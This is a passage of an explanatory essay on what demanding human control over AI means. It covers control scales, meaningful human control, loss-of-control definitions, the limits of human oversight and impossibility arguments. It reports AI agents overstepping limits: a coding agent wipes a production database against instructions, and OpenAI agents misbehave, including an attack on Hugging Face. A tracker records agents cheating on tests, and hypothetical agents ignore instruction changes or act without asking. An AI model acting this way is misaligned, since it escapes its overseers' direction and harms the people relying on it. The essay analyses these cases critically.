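- Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger wants a restroom and pulls in at the next rest stop.
- Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for an order. It stops at a gym because it believes the passenger would benefit from a workout.

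From explicit to delegated control, the car relies less on the passenger's words and more on its own judgment, but safety does not rise or fall steadily. The explicit car obeys exactly and may get the passenger killed. The implicit car is safer because it departs slightly from the order. The aligned car does better still if it has guessed correctly, but if the passenger had smelled smoke, driving on to a rest stop could be fatal, and the explicit car would have saved him. The delegated car might keep him healthier than any of the others, but he no longer has any say in where he goes.

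Yampolskiy concludes that people can't have both control and safety. Humans who keep control may give contradictory or malicious orders, and if the AI has control, humans don't. (He also argues that nobody can fully control advanced AI.) But cars, at least, can offer most of both. Under implicit control, the passenger decides whether to stop and the car decides where. Elevator passengers similarly choose the floor but normally can't open the doors between floors. Yampolskiy, though, is concerned with the worst case of a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and he thinks partial safety is worthless when human survival is at stake.

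The bare demand also requires different things at different points on Yampolskiy's scale. He thought assistants such as Siri were already under explicit control in 2020, so in that sense the demand was easy to meet, though few people would want a powerful machine to take every order literally. If "control" means delegated control, the demand contradicts itself, because he describes delegated control as the AI being in control.

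### Meaningful human control

Campaigners and philosophers have spent more than a decade trying to specify what a demand for control means for autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. The British government had promised parliament that its weapon systems would always remain under human control. Article 36, a British organization that campaigns for legal limits on weapons, responded to that policy in *Killer Robots* (2013). It wanted international law to require "meaningful human control" over individual attacks. According to a summary by the campaign Stop Killer Robots, the paper identified areas where the policy needed more detail to avoid being "so ambiguous as to be meaningless". The government later accepted that working definitions, including one of "human control", were "an essential first step" for international talks in 2017, according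 to Article 36's news item *UK government*.

The phrase "meaningful human control" won wide agreement before anyone had a detailed theory of it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) set out to supply one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They point out that having a person "in the loop" isn't enough, because that person may only press a button whenever a light comes on, may lack influence over the parts of the process that matter most morally, or may not understand what the machine can do. They adapted a theory of "guidance control", which John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza had developed to explain how people can be responsible for actions that have causes outside them. From it they derived two conditions that any system under meaningful human control has to meet.

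The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) compares this to a thermometer, whose mercury tracks temperature but not humidity. A weapon that tracked only enemy uniforms would fail the condition, because it would fire on soldiers who had surrendered when a lawful commander would have reason to hold fire.

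The tracing condition requires that people can trace what the system does back to at least one human involved in its design or use. In Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues' version, that human must have a proper moral and technical understanding of the system. Neither condition requires a person to approve each action, and neither mentions a stop button. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven present them only as necessary conditions, so a system could meet both and still not be under meaningful human control.

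An engineer would have trouble building to these conditions because it is unclear who the relevant human is or how a machine would recognize a moral reason. To help, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues propose four properties, which they apply to automated cars and to software that scores job applicants' video interviews.

One property is an explicit boundary on where the system may operate. Carmakers already specify the roads and weather conditions an automated car can handle. Under this proposal, the boundary would also cover what the system ought to do, since a hammer can be used as a weapon but ought not to be. A second property is that people and machines have compatible pictures of the situation. A crash is likely if the driver thinks the car is steering while the car's software is relying on the driver. The third is that nobody's responsibility exceeds their authority, and nobody's authority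 exceeds their ability. A manager who signs off on the software's list of candidates without assessing anyone has authority but isn't really using any ability. The fourth is a link between human decisions and machine actions that works in both directions. People should know when they make a decision that they will be answerable for it, and others should be able to find out afterwards which decisions led to a given result.

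An inspector could check some of this, for example by reading the logs or measuring how much warning a driver gets, but the moral boundary is harder to check. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues concede that it will remain blurred, partly because people disagree about morality, so the property gives engineers the least help in the most controversial cases.

Critics have objected that the word "meaningful" conceals disagreements of this kind. Article 36 had asked for control over individual attacks, but *Considering how meaningful human control might move the discussion forward*, from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), noted that others were repeating the phrase without mentioning individual attacks. Some readers could then take it to mean control over weapon systems, and others control over those systems' critical functions. The adjective may not matter much. The Australian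 Army Research Centre's *Autonomous weapon systems international law and meaningful human control* quotes a briefing paper in which Article 36 listed "significant", "appropriate", "proper" and "necessary" as alternatives for the same or a similar concept. Governments can agree on words like these while disagreeing about which weapons the words forbid.

In *What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?* (2022), the philosopher Jovana Davidovic worries more about the pretense of control than about vagueness. The paper discusses CODE, an American project for groups of drones supervised by one person. The operator chooses the search area, confirms the target and approves the plan of attack, and so seems to have plenty of control. But developers test such systems together with their operators, and when the results aren't accurate enough, the developers often change what the operator sees. In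 an invented case, testers distrust a correct identification whenever the target is beside something that looks like a school bus. The developers remove the misleading detail, and the testers start to agree with the machine. Every such change makes the system more accurate, but it also makes the operator's approval less of an independent check.

Davidovic adds that some systems, such as ship defenses that react at superhuman speed, may work better with no human in the loop. If so, safety is no reason to require one, because human direction would not make these systems safer, just as it did not make Yampolskiy's car safer.

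These objections count more against the phrase "meaningful human control" than against the tracking and tracing conditions, which clearly exclude some arrangements. A weapon fails the tracing condition if its only supervisors press a button by reflex and its designers never understood what it might do. But the drones in Davidovic's example might pass both conditions, if they respond to the commander's reasons and somebody in the chain understands the drones. A supporter of the theory could say that control never depended on the operator's approval, but that answer won't satisfy anybody who took "human control" to mean that a person makes the final decision.

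### What counts as losing control

Loss of control has proved no easier to define. In *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues at the AI safety organization Apollo Research looked for a definition that policymakers could act on and didn't find one. They got little help from other industries. In the nuclear industry, for example, "loss of control" can refer to an explosion like the one at Chernobyl or to a missing radioactive source.

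They then compared two definitions that many experts had helped write, using a case in which an AI coding system wiped a company's production database after users had told it not to change anything. This counts as loss of control under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, because the users couldn't reliably direct the system. It doesn't count under the International AI Safety Report, which requires "no clear path to regaining control", because the users regained control easily. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control, uses the term even more broadly than the European code, describing a chatbot that gets around a guardrail as technically a case of it.

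Stix and colleagues respond by sorting cases along two axes. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun. They distinguish three degrees:

| Degree | Severity and persistence |
|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm or inconvenience, fairly easy to contain |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage, difficult and perhaps very costly to contain, but possible |
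| Strict loss of control | Maximal and permanent, such as human extinction |

They reviewed 130 works to see where published scenarios fell and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, only 12 of them concrete enough to estimate the economic damage. They set the upper limit of Deviation at about $1.4 billion, a US government threshold for a national-level event, adjusted for inflation.

The graph Stix and colleagues drew is less informative than its two axes suggest. The scenarios included so little detail about persistence that they used the same dollar estimate for both axes. The graph therefore can't show a mild harm that nobody can stop, or a terrible one that somebody stops quickly. The least costly of the 12 scenarios came to about $30 billion, so none was a Deviation, the category where the wiped database would presumably belong. The scale also measures only how bad an event is, so somebody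 still has to decide whether anyone lost control. Chin and colleagues similarly complain that Stix and colleagues never define control itself.

Even so, the demand that AI be controlled can mean very different things depending on which of the three degrees it covers. Almost everyone will agree that AI must not cause human extinction, but a rule that AI must never cause even a Deviation would require any company to withdraw a coding system that might delete a customer's files.

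### Whether there was any control to lose

The engineer Edward Lee argues in *Are We Losing Control?* (2021) that humans aren't losing control of technology because they never had it. He finds the idea of 7.8 billion people collectively controlling anything absurd. For most of his forty years of writing software, he regarded the results as his own creations, a view he now calls "digital creationism". He now thinks that programming tools, existing code and the surrounding culture shaped them more than his decisions did. He quotes the French philosopher Alain, who observed that builders in Brittany copy the fishing boats that come back, so in a sense the sea designs them. *Are We In Control?* (Lee, 2024) adds that even if every designer made ethical decisions, this would give little assurance of good results.

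This argument is about outcomes and about humanity as a whole. It does little to show that a particular company can't switch off a particular machine, though Lee doubts that a human in the loop would help if the machine were influencing that human. He also concedes that people can "nudge" technology, much as gentle pushes can redirect a supertanker. If the nudges reliably bring the tanker into port, the crew is in control by Chin and colleagues' definition. Chin and colleagues respond in much the same way to social theorists who hold that outsiders can only disturb a social system, not command it.

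The remaining disagreement is about how reliable the nudges are. Lee cites privacy laws, which he thinks have done little except burden people with small print and annoying pop-ups. Chin and colleagues give a more encouraging example. Countries noticed that the ozone layer was thinning, agreed to ban the chemicals responsible, and have seen it gradually recover. So humanity has controlled at least one global outcome. Lee is still right to be suspicious of the word "stay" in "humans must stay in control", which presupposes that they already control whatever the speaker has in mind.

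### A hospital's purchasing agent

Suppose a hospital puts an AI agent in charge of its purchasing, and the finance director tells it to cut the cost of supplies by 5%. The purchasing manager has to approve every order and can shut the agent down with one click. There are 300 orders a day, and she approves them all. The agent finds that one factory sells intravenous saline more cheaply than its competitors, and moves all the hospital's saline orders there. The agent meets its target, but in January a flood closes the factory, and the hospital has to postpone operations for two weeks.

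The hospital controlled the system throughout, since the manager could have directed, corrected or stopped the agent at any time, but it didn't control the outcome that mattered most. It met only the first of Chin and colleagues' four requirements, the freedom to set and change its goals. The agent's loop sensed prices but not the danger of relying on one factory. The hospital lacked variety because it had no second supplier, and the goal of saving money was misaligned with the goal of treating patients. The finance director and the surgeons would disagree about who had lost control, because he got exactly what he wanted and they didn't.

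The agent was under explicit control on Yampolskiy's scale. Under implicit control, it would have cut costs while keeping a safe reserve of saline. Under aligned control, it would have inferred that the director didn't want to save money at the expense of surgery, and might have cut spending on office furniture instead. Under delegated control, it might have concluded that vaccines would save more lives and bought those without asking anyone.

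The agent fails the tracking condition because it responded to the price of saline rather than to the reason hospitals buy it. Whether it meets the tracing condition is doubtful. The manager's name is on every approval, but nobody can properly assess 300 orders a day, so her authority exceeded her ability. On Stix and colleagues' scale, the shortage is at most a Deviation. It may not be a loss of control at all, since the agent did what the director told it to.

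In a second hypothetical hospital, the agent keeps the shelves full and every operation goes ahead on time. This hospital has dismissed its purchasing staff and scrapped its old ordering software. The agent ignores any change to its instructions, nobody there understands how it works, and shutting it down would stop all deliveries.

| Sense of control | First hospital | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|
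| Can staff direct, correct and stop the agent? | Yes | They can only stop it, at the cost of all deliveries |
| Do patients get their operations? | No | Yes |
| Can the hospital set new goals and achieve them? | It can set them, but not reliably achieve them | Not if the agent has to do anything differently |
| Does the agent track the hospital's reasons? | No | Yes, until those reasons change |
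| Can people trace its actions to someone who understands it? | Doubtful | Not to anyone at the hospital |

The second hospital fails Chin and colleagues' definition of control as soon as it wants something new, because the definition includes being able to replace one's goals. It still looks successful if judged only by outcomes. It has suffered no harm so far, but any harm that did begin would be very hard to interrupt. Stix and colleagues' two axes can describe this combination, although their graph can't show it.

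Telling both hospitals that their purchasing agents must be controlled would ask something different of each. The first could reply that it already has an off switch. To control its operations as well, it would have to pay a second saline supplier, which would use up some of the 5% it had saved. The second would have to hire purchasing staff again and keep them in practice, even though the agent leaves them almost nothing to do.

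## Whether developers will keep AI under control without being told

Either hospital would probably have chosen a different purchasing agent if it had known what to expect, and a company that sold many agents like these would run short of customers. So perhaps nobody needs to demand control. Buyers want machines that follow instructions, which gives companies a reason to build them, and engineers have long experience of making powerful machines safe. If that is enough to keep AI under control, the bare demand fails Rodney Brooks's test, because it wouldn't require any developer to do anything differently.

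Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. The people who build AI want products they can control.
2. Ordinary engineering gives them that control.
3. It will go on doing so as AI systems become more capable.
4. Everyone whose conduct matters will use it.

It follows that advanced AI will stay under control whether or not anyone demands it. The argument depends on every premise, because with even one exception, the demand would still apply to somebody.

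### Safeguards nobody has to ask for

The psychologist Steven Pinker came close to stating all of this in *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now* (2019), where he answered Stuart Russell, the computer scientist who co-wrote the field's standard textbook. Russell had listed five ways in which people would manage the risks of AI, and Pinker saw these as reasons why the fears were misguided to begin with. He complained of a "two-step" in which people imagine an outlandish technology with no obvious safeguards, and then point out that we must have safeguards. "Well, yes; that's the point," he replied. He accepted that a machine with the single goal of making paperclips might wreak havoc, but argued that nobody would build one, because nobody builds complex technology to pursue one goal at any cost, and he gave the safety guard on his food processor as an example.

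Pinker had earlier mocked the idea that self-driving cars would "make a beeline across sidewalks and parks". Fortune (2018) called his remark silly because Elon Musk and others feared general AI, which could make any decision a human can, whereas the software in a car is narrow. That reply raises a doubt about whether the precautions engineers take with cars would be enough for a general system, but it doesn't rebut Pinker's point about how engineers work.

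In their 2023 essay *AI Is Easy to Control*, Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose gave technical reasons for confidence that AI can be controlled, and put the risk of human extinction from AI at 1%. They compared training an AI with raising a child. Parents can't see or edit what happens in a child's brain, so they rely on rewards, punishments and good examples. Developers can read every number in a neural network and adjust all of them by gradient descent, which repeatedly nudges the numbers in whatever direction improves the network's performance. Pope and Belrose argued that if part of a network were secretly plotting to kill its makers, training would dismantle that part and put it to better use. They also argued that developers can repeat an experiment as often as they like, wiping the system's memory each time, and that each generation of controllable AI can help them control the next.

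Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, gave the fullest version of this argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They regard AI as "a tool that we can and should remain in control of", and think this requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. Engineers already have many ways to control AI. A circuit breaker halts a system when it crosses a safety threshold. The principle of "least privilege" gives a program access only to what its task requires. Designers can make actions reversible, auditors can test a system before release, and monitoring software can alert a human to possible problems.

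"AI as Normal Technology" also predicts that companies will use methods for controlling AI, because "poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense." If a robot told to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible tried to steal them, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before they trusted it with anything important.

But anyone who cites Narayanan and Kapoor to show that the demand for control is redundant is using their premises to support a conclusion they reject. They want regulators to fill the gaps that markets leave, though they disagree with people who want extraordinary measures. They also exclude military AI from their analysis. Their later *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* warns that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable.

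### Bridges that don't fall down

The best line for the redundancy argument comes from Russell himself, who remarked that civil engineers speak of building bridges, not "bridges that don't fall down". Pinker quoted this with approval in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. On his reading, "controlled AI" is redundant in the same way, because an AI system that its makers can't control is badly engineered.

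Russell meant the remark as a criticism of his own field. Working out whether a bridge will stand is part of a civil engineer's job, and he thought AI researchers should treat safety the same way but didn't believe they did yet. AI is usually built by giving a machine an objective and letting it optimize. Russell argued that this would become less and less tenable because people can't specify their objectives completely and correctly. He proposed machines that are uncertain about what people want and therefore defer to them. According to TIME's *Stuart Russell*, by 2023 he thought it more likely that general-purpose AI would arrive before anyone had worked out how to make it safe.

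Pinker and Russell can agree about how people in a mature discipline talk and still disagree about whether AI is one. Neither reading of the comparison mentions that civil engineers can leave "that don't fall down" unsaid because building codes set out the requirement in detail and inspectors check that it is met. Narayanan and Kapoor list industries in which companies competed by neglecting safety, among them American steamboats, meatpacking and garment factories. By their account, these races ended when regulation made companies bear the costs of their own carelessness. People once had to ask for safety that they can now take for granted.

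### What customers will pay for

Self-driving cars provide the best evidence that developers want to control AI and that doing so is profitable. Narayanan and Kapoor compare four companies. Waymo, which has a reputation for caution, had the best safety record and the most commercial success. Cruise was more aggressive and was about to shut down, Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, and Tesla faced lawsuits. Noema's *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* reports that Waymo's own figures show 93% fewer pedestrian injuries and 96% fewer intersection crashes, and that peer-reviewed analyses have reached similar conclusions.

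Even so, Waymo's cars drove past stopped school buses in Austin and Atlanta. The company issued a recall, but officials in Austin reported further incidents after an earlier software update, according to Skeptic's *Driverless Cars and Human Error*. A careful company with a strong incentive to fix a fault may still need more than one attempt.

Self-driving car companies were also under pressure from regulators. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute much of Cruise's failure to the loss of its license, and they credit the constant threat of revocation with restraining the other companies. IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* predicts that without enough regulation and clear standards, companies will cut corners to get their cars to market. Developers of other kinds of AI may not face a similar threat. Tschider points out in *Humans Outside the Loop* that the law offers very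 few remedies when AI companies create unsafe products.

Social media turned out differently from cars, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge. The algorithms that choose what users see are a kind of AI, and the companies that run them arguably neglected safety while competing with TikTok. When a driverless car hits a cyclist, everybody knows whose car it was, but nobody can show which feed made a teenager miserable, and researchers still disagree about whether feeds do such harm at all. The companies could rewrite the algorithms whenever they liked, but parents and governments couldn't get the outcomes they wanted. A company's wish for a controllable product protects other people only when harm to them also hurts the company.

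Even customers who value control may value speed more. In a talk titled *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, the AI researcher John Schulman predicted that companies run by AIs could operate much faster than companies run by humans, since AIs think faster and are easier to manage. Narayanan and Kapoor also describe an "ever-present temptation" to let AI complete larger tasks without human involvement. They think the resulting errors will discourage companies from going too far. That is plausible if the errors appear quickly and the company suffers the consequences, but less so if the first hundred unsupervised projects go well.

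### People who are there to check

The most familiar safeguard is a person who checks the machine's work, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect little from it. They argue that requiring a human to approve every action removes most of the benefit of automation, so either the human starts approving actions without checking them or a less safe competitor wins. The hospital purchasing manager would need ten hours to check her 300 daily orders at two minutes each, while a rival hospital that checked only the fifteen largest would finish in half an hour.

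Ben Green's 2022 review, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee the algorithms government officials use. Green concluded from the available research that people mostly can't provide this oversight. They defer to an algorithm when they shouldn't, and when they overrule it they often make the decision worse. He also thought the policies could do harm, because an agency can point to its human reviewer to justify using a faulty algorithm. He wanted agencies to produce evidence that their form of oversight works before they adopt an algorithm.

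*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* reports an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. About 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany with backgrounds in human resources or banking made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system. Some received advice from a system that discriminated, and others from one that the researchers had programmed to be fair. The professionals were equally likely to follow either system, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. The fair system led to less gender bias, although participants' own prejudices still affected their choices. In interviews, participants put their companies' interests ahead of fairness.

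Two experiments from 2025 suggest that flawed AI advice sways people's decisions. For *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson and colleagues asked 528 people to screen résumés with simulated AI advice. Participants given no advice or unbiased advice chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the advice favored one race, participants favored it too, up to 90% of the time. In Pakistan, Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors six written cases to diagnose, with suggestions from a chatbot. All the doctors had taken a course on using AI. For one group, the researchers planted errors in the suggestions for three cases. That group scored about 73% on average, compared with 85% for the doctors who saw the original suggestions.

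None of these people faced the consequences of a real decision, and some might have been more careful if they had. They also judged advice one case at a time, which differs from supervising an agent that acts on its own. Still, the professionals and the trained doctors are about as qualified as the reviewers a company is likely to employ. In the European experiment, using a better system reduced bias, but having people check a worse one did not.

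The best-known success of human oversight is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly judged that a warning of incoming American missiles was a false alarm. Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term "Human on the Loop"* (2021) cites his case but warns that it could be disastrous to assume that any human in or near the loop can oversee a complex system. Petrov understood the warning system well and had to make one major decision, while the purchasing manager has to make 300 small decisions.

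Narayanan and Kapoor can accept all of this. They treat approval of every action as one extreme form of oversight, and the trials didn't test circuit breakers or limits on access. So the evidence shows that one cheap and popular safeguard provides much less control than it seems to, but not that ordinary engineering fails to provide control.

### Whether the methods will keep working

Critics of Pope and Belrose mostly objected that being able to see inside a network is not the same as understanding it. *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"* describes a "huge gap" between having a network's numbers and knowing what is going on inside it. Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose*, illustrated the gap by comparing an airplane that tends to pitch left when the air pressure is unusually low with a language model that always answers "apple" rather than "banana"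 to some prompt. The airplane's designers could probably explain its behavior fairly quickly, but a satisfying explanation of the model's answer might take decades of work.

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, also argued that Pope and Belrose's evidence applied only to AI trained much like today's language models. An experiment doesn't change a language model, so developers can repeat the test. An AI that kept learning as it worked would change even from reading a newspaper, and earlier results might no longer hold. Belrose thought the argument would apply to almost any AI whose internal numbers developers can optimize directly, not just to language models.

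Narayanan and Kapoor have a different reason to expect control to last. They doubt that AI will become meaningfully more capable than people assisted by AI. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, objects that this is nearly true by definition, since any improvement in the AI also improves the team. In chess, for example, Garry Kasparov maintained for years that a human with a computer could beat the strongest computer alone, but by about 2013 the human partner had become useless. Narayanan and Kapoor concede the point for chess and attribute it to the machine's speed. The reply also cites a case that doesn't depend on speed. Human methods of predicting protein structure had stalled at about 40% accuracy, and the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90%.

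If people can no longer improve on a machine's decisions, their approval of those decisions is a weak check. They might still be able to turn the machine off or restrict what it can access. In Narayanan and Kapoor's example, the operators of a nuclear reactor leave the fastest responses to automatic systems and keep control of the plant as a whole.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity*, offer a way to state what is at issue. They write

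G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

where C_AI(t) stands for the consequential capabilities of AI systems at time t, and C_control(t) for the combined ability of developers, governments and institutions to understand, monitor and interrupt them. If the first grows faster than the second, the gap G widens. It doesn't follow that control is inadequate, because the existing safeguards may have some margin to spare. Equally, a gap that stays the same may already be unsafe. Nobody has an agreed scale for either quantity, so the formula can't produce a number, but it does show that the redundancy argument could survive a widening gap for a while.

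The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that frontier models are getting harder to oversee. This counts against the assumption that current methods will keep working without further effort, whatever theory implies about the ultimate limits of control. Narayanan and Kapoor do not assume this. They call deception by AI a "mere engineering problem", though an important one that developers must address throughout a system's use.

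### Who will use the methods

Byrnes assumed, for the sake of argument, that controlling AI has an easy technical solution, but he still expected some AI to escape control because some people wouldn't use the solution. People badly want to make money, win wars or impress their colleagues, and some will decide that the best way to succeed is to build an AI that pursues the same goal just as strongly. Others will trust a safeguard that doesn't work, or think it unethical to create minds with no aspirations of their own. A few would welcome AI as the next step of evolution, and a few would let an AI run uncontrolled just to see what happened.

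Byrnes therefore expected a world with both closely supervised AIs and uncontrolled ones. He thought humanity's survival in that world would depend on regulation and on whether attack turns out to be easier than defense, and he allowed that reasonable people could disagree.

Kapoor and Narayanan's own argument makes it hard to dismiss the people on his list on the ground that only a few rich companies can build the most capable systems. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they argue against trying to keep dangerous capabilities out of circulation, because the core techniques are widely known and adversaries can match the leaders within months. If they are right, the number of developers who would have to behave well is large and growing. They propose relying instead on resilience, meaning society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm from any source.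 Resilience would limit the damage from an uncontrolled system, but it wouldn't bring the system under control.

Even the leading companies differ a great deal in what they achieve. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which covers 25 test scenarios and records how often AI agents cheat on the tasks in them:

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
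|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Cheating on a test is very different from escaping human control, and a difference in cheating rates between two models may reflect skill or the models' ages more than how much a company cares. But Google made both the third model and the last, so a company that knows how to get the rate down to 8% in one model can still have another with a rate nearly eight times as high.

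Averages are misleading here because a small share of badly behaved systems can cause most of the trouble. Suppose the best model on the list did 95% of the world's AI work, the worst did 5%, and both, unrealistically, cheated as often at work as in the tests. The worst model would account for about four-fifths of all the cheating (0.05 × 62.8 = 3.14, compared with 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76). The demand for control would be redundant only if the developers of the worst models improved them without being pressed to.

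### Accidents and repairs

OpenAI had strong reasons to keep its agents under control, yet by mid-October 2026 it had disclosed 19 cases of misbehavior by them, according to Fortune. One of its incidents that year was an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Defenders of the redundancy argument can reply that accidents are how engineers learn. Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) compares the attack to the Morris worm of 1988, a program that a graduate student released to measure the size of the internet. The worm ran out of control and disabled some 6,000 machines, about a tenth of the network. Strangers at several universities analyzed it overnight, and the shock led to the founding of the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) at Carnegie Mellon University.

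In 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, Nvidia launched an alliance of more than 40 companies and other organizations to share tools for protecting software and AI agents, according to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*. A few months later, OpenAI's newest model scored best in Gray Swan's tests. That could mean the company has learned lessons, but the tracker is too new to show how OpenAI's earlier models would have scored.

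The details of the worm story are less comforting. CERT was officially announced five weeks after the attack, and its first team had four part-time workers, some of whom knew nothing about security. Much of the world still had no equivalent when the Melissa virus struck in 1999. An international network took most of two decades to form, and the Foundation for American Innovation's article warns that there isn't that much time now. The article's title can also be read as undercutting its case, because the sociologist Charles Perrow wrote about "normal accidents" in 1984 to argue that some complex systems will fail however well people manage them, and that society might do better to redesign or abandon them.

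Kapoor and Narayanan give a more encouraging example, software that finds security flaws automatically. It was far better at this than any unaided human, anybody could download it, and it ended up helping defenders more than attackers. But they stress that such efforts "are not automatic; they require investment and planning", and they complain that the American government has done little of either. Thompson, the journalist they were answering, had summarized their historical point as saying that a new technology normally goes through a period of "safety chaos" before regulation catches up. Regulation catches up because people press for it, so the history of technologies that became safe is poor evidence that nobody needs to demand safety.

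To learn from an accident, people must also be able to stop it and work out what went wrong. The Morris worm's author couldn't stop it once he had released it, but it was a small program, and the experts who analyzed it that night understood software better than he did. A system more capable than those experts would have been much harder to stop and analyze.

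## Whether a more capable system can be controlled

A system might be so capable that nobody could stop it. Philosophers commonly hold that "ought" implies "can", meaning that people have a duty to do something only if they are able to do it. If nobody can control advanced AI, it seems that nobody has a duty to control it, and the bare demand for control no longer applies.

But the duty moves to an earlier decision. A man who can't swim has no duty to swim out to a drowning child, but he does have a duty not to take a job as a lifeguard. The same reasoning applies to AI developers:

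1. Nobody may run an advanced AI system that humans can't control.
2. Humans can't control advanced AI systems.
3. Therefore, nobody may run one.

A natural reading of "advanced AI must be controlled" is that nobody should build advanced AI unless it can be controlled. If someone proved that control is impossible, this would amount to a demand not to build advanced AI at all, which would end the plans of every leading laboratory. The proof would therefore make the demand far more substantive. It would defeat the demand only on a different reading, that humans must build advanced AI and also control it, because nobody could comply with that.

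The kind of ban the second line supports depends on what "impossible" means. Yampolskiy quotes Yudkowsky's observation that people use the word both for what somebody has proved from stated axioms and for "I can't see any way to do that." A proof would support a permanent ban, while not seeing a way supports a ban until somebody finds one, which is roughly what the Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement calls for. Yampolskiy also quotes Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, who thought that even a proof of impossibility would help, because everyone could more easily agree not to build dangerous systems.

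### Ashby's law

A person who oversees an AI system has a limited number of ways to respond to it, and Ross Ashby's law of requisite variety shows what such a limit costs. Chin and colleagues took their requirement of variety from this law. It describes a controller that meets a disturbance D and chooses a response R, which together determine the outcome O. Ashby assumed that if the controller always gave the same response, different disturbances would lead to different outcomes. It follows that

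H(O) ≥ H(D) − H(R)

where H stands for variety in bits, the base-2 logarithm of the number of possibilities when all are equally likely.

Suppose a controller has 10 responses available for 1,000 possible disturbances. At least one response must cover 100 or more disturbances, and those lead to at least 100 different outcomes. In bits, the variety of outcomes is at least 9.966 − 3.322 = 6.644. The controller can narrow the outcomes a great deal, but it can't reduce them to one.

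If the disturbances are the things an AI system might do, every new ability adds to them, while its overseers have about as many responses as before. The overseers may also be too slow. Chin and colleagues point out that a thermostat that reads the temperature once a year won't keep a room warm, however powerful the heater. A supervisor who reads an agent's log every morning has a similar problem if the agent acts every second. Chin and colleagues also cite a theorem by Ashby and Roger Conant that a good controller needs a model of whatever it controls, and people may have no adequate model of a machine whose plans they can't follow.

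The usual reply is that a controller need only govern the outcomes it cares about. A parent at a playground doesn't mind which games the children play, as long as nobody runs into the road, and a fence prevents that without responding to anything the children do. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* accounts for this kind of passive reduction in variety by subtracting a further term, K, for "buffering". It gives the example of a bacterium that can only increase or decrease the rate of its random movements, yet usually finds food and avoids poison in a complicated environment. So the popular version of the law, that a controller needs at least as much variety as whatever disturbs it, is false in general.

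The law also doesn't apply to an off switch, for a different reason. Cutting a machine's power turns it off whatever it was doing, so a single response covers all 1,000 disturbances. This breaks Ashby's assumption that different disturbances lead to different outcomes. People can therefore stop a machine without matching its variety, but they need to know when to press the switch, and they can't use it to steer the machine.

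*What is a Systems Approach?* (2008) notes that Ashby's law depends largely on how disturbances are counted. Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, went further and called the law "a limited tautology" that could lead designers to overlook good options. This is partly right, since the result follows by counting once Ashby's assumption is accepted. But the result can still inform people who haven't worked it out. For example, a politician who promises that humans will direct everything an advanced system does may not realize that this would require either an enormous number of overseers or a system that can't do very much.

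### Proofs of impossibility

Yampolskiy starts with the burden of proof. Computer scientists normally check that a problem isn't unsolvable before they invest in solving it, and in 2020 he could find no proof or rigorous argument that humans can control highly capable machines. He also found no rigorous proof that such control is impossible, so this part of his case supports caution more than impossibility.

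Yampolskiy defends his focus on the worst case, a self-improving superintelligence, by arguing that anyone who could control that could control anything easier. This is true, but people might fail to control a superintelligence and still control every system short of it. Yampolskiy says that a program that only plays tic-tac-toe is fully controllable, and he left the cases in between for later work. Most of what laboratories will build in the next few years probably falls among those cases.

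He concludes that people can make AI safer but never 100% safe. Engineers would say the same of airplanes, though a plane crash can't cause human extinction. If demanding control means demanding certainty, he has a good case that it amounts to a ban on advanced AI. He has much less to say against a demand that the chance of losing control be very small.

One argument he quotes is that proving an advanced AI program safe can't guarantee that every version of it will remain safe. Somebody else can copy the program, strip out the safety features and distribute the result too widely for anyone to recall it. Anyone who demands that all advanced AI stay under control, everywhere, is therefore asking for control over who can copy and alter it.

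The nearest thing to a mathematical proof comes from Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, which a journal published in 2021. They asked whether a checking program could examine any other program, together with its input, and always say correctly whether running it would harm people. They argued as follows:

1. Suppose that such a checker exists.
2. Take any program T and write a new program that first runs T and then, if T ever finishes, does something harmful.
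3. The new program harms people if and only if T finishes, so the checker can tell whether T finishes.
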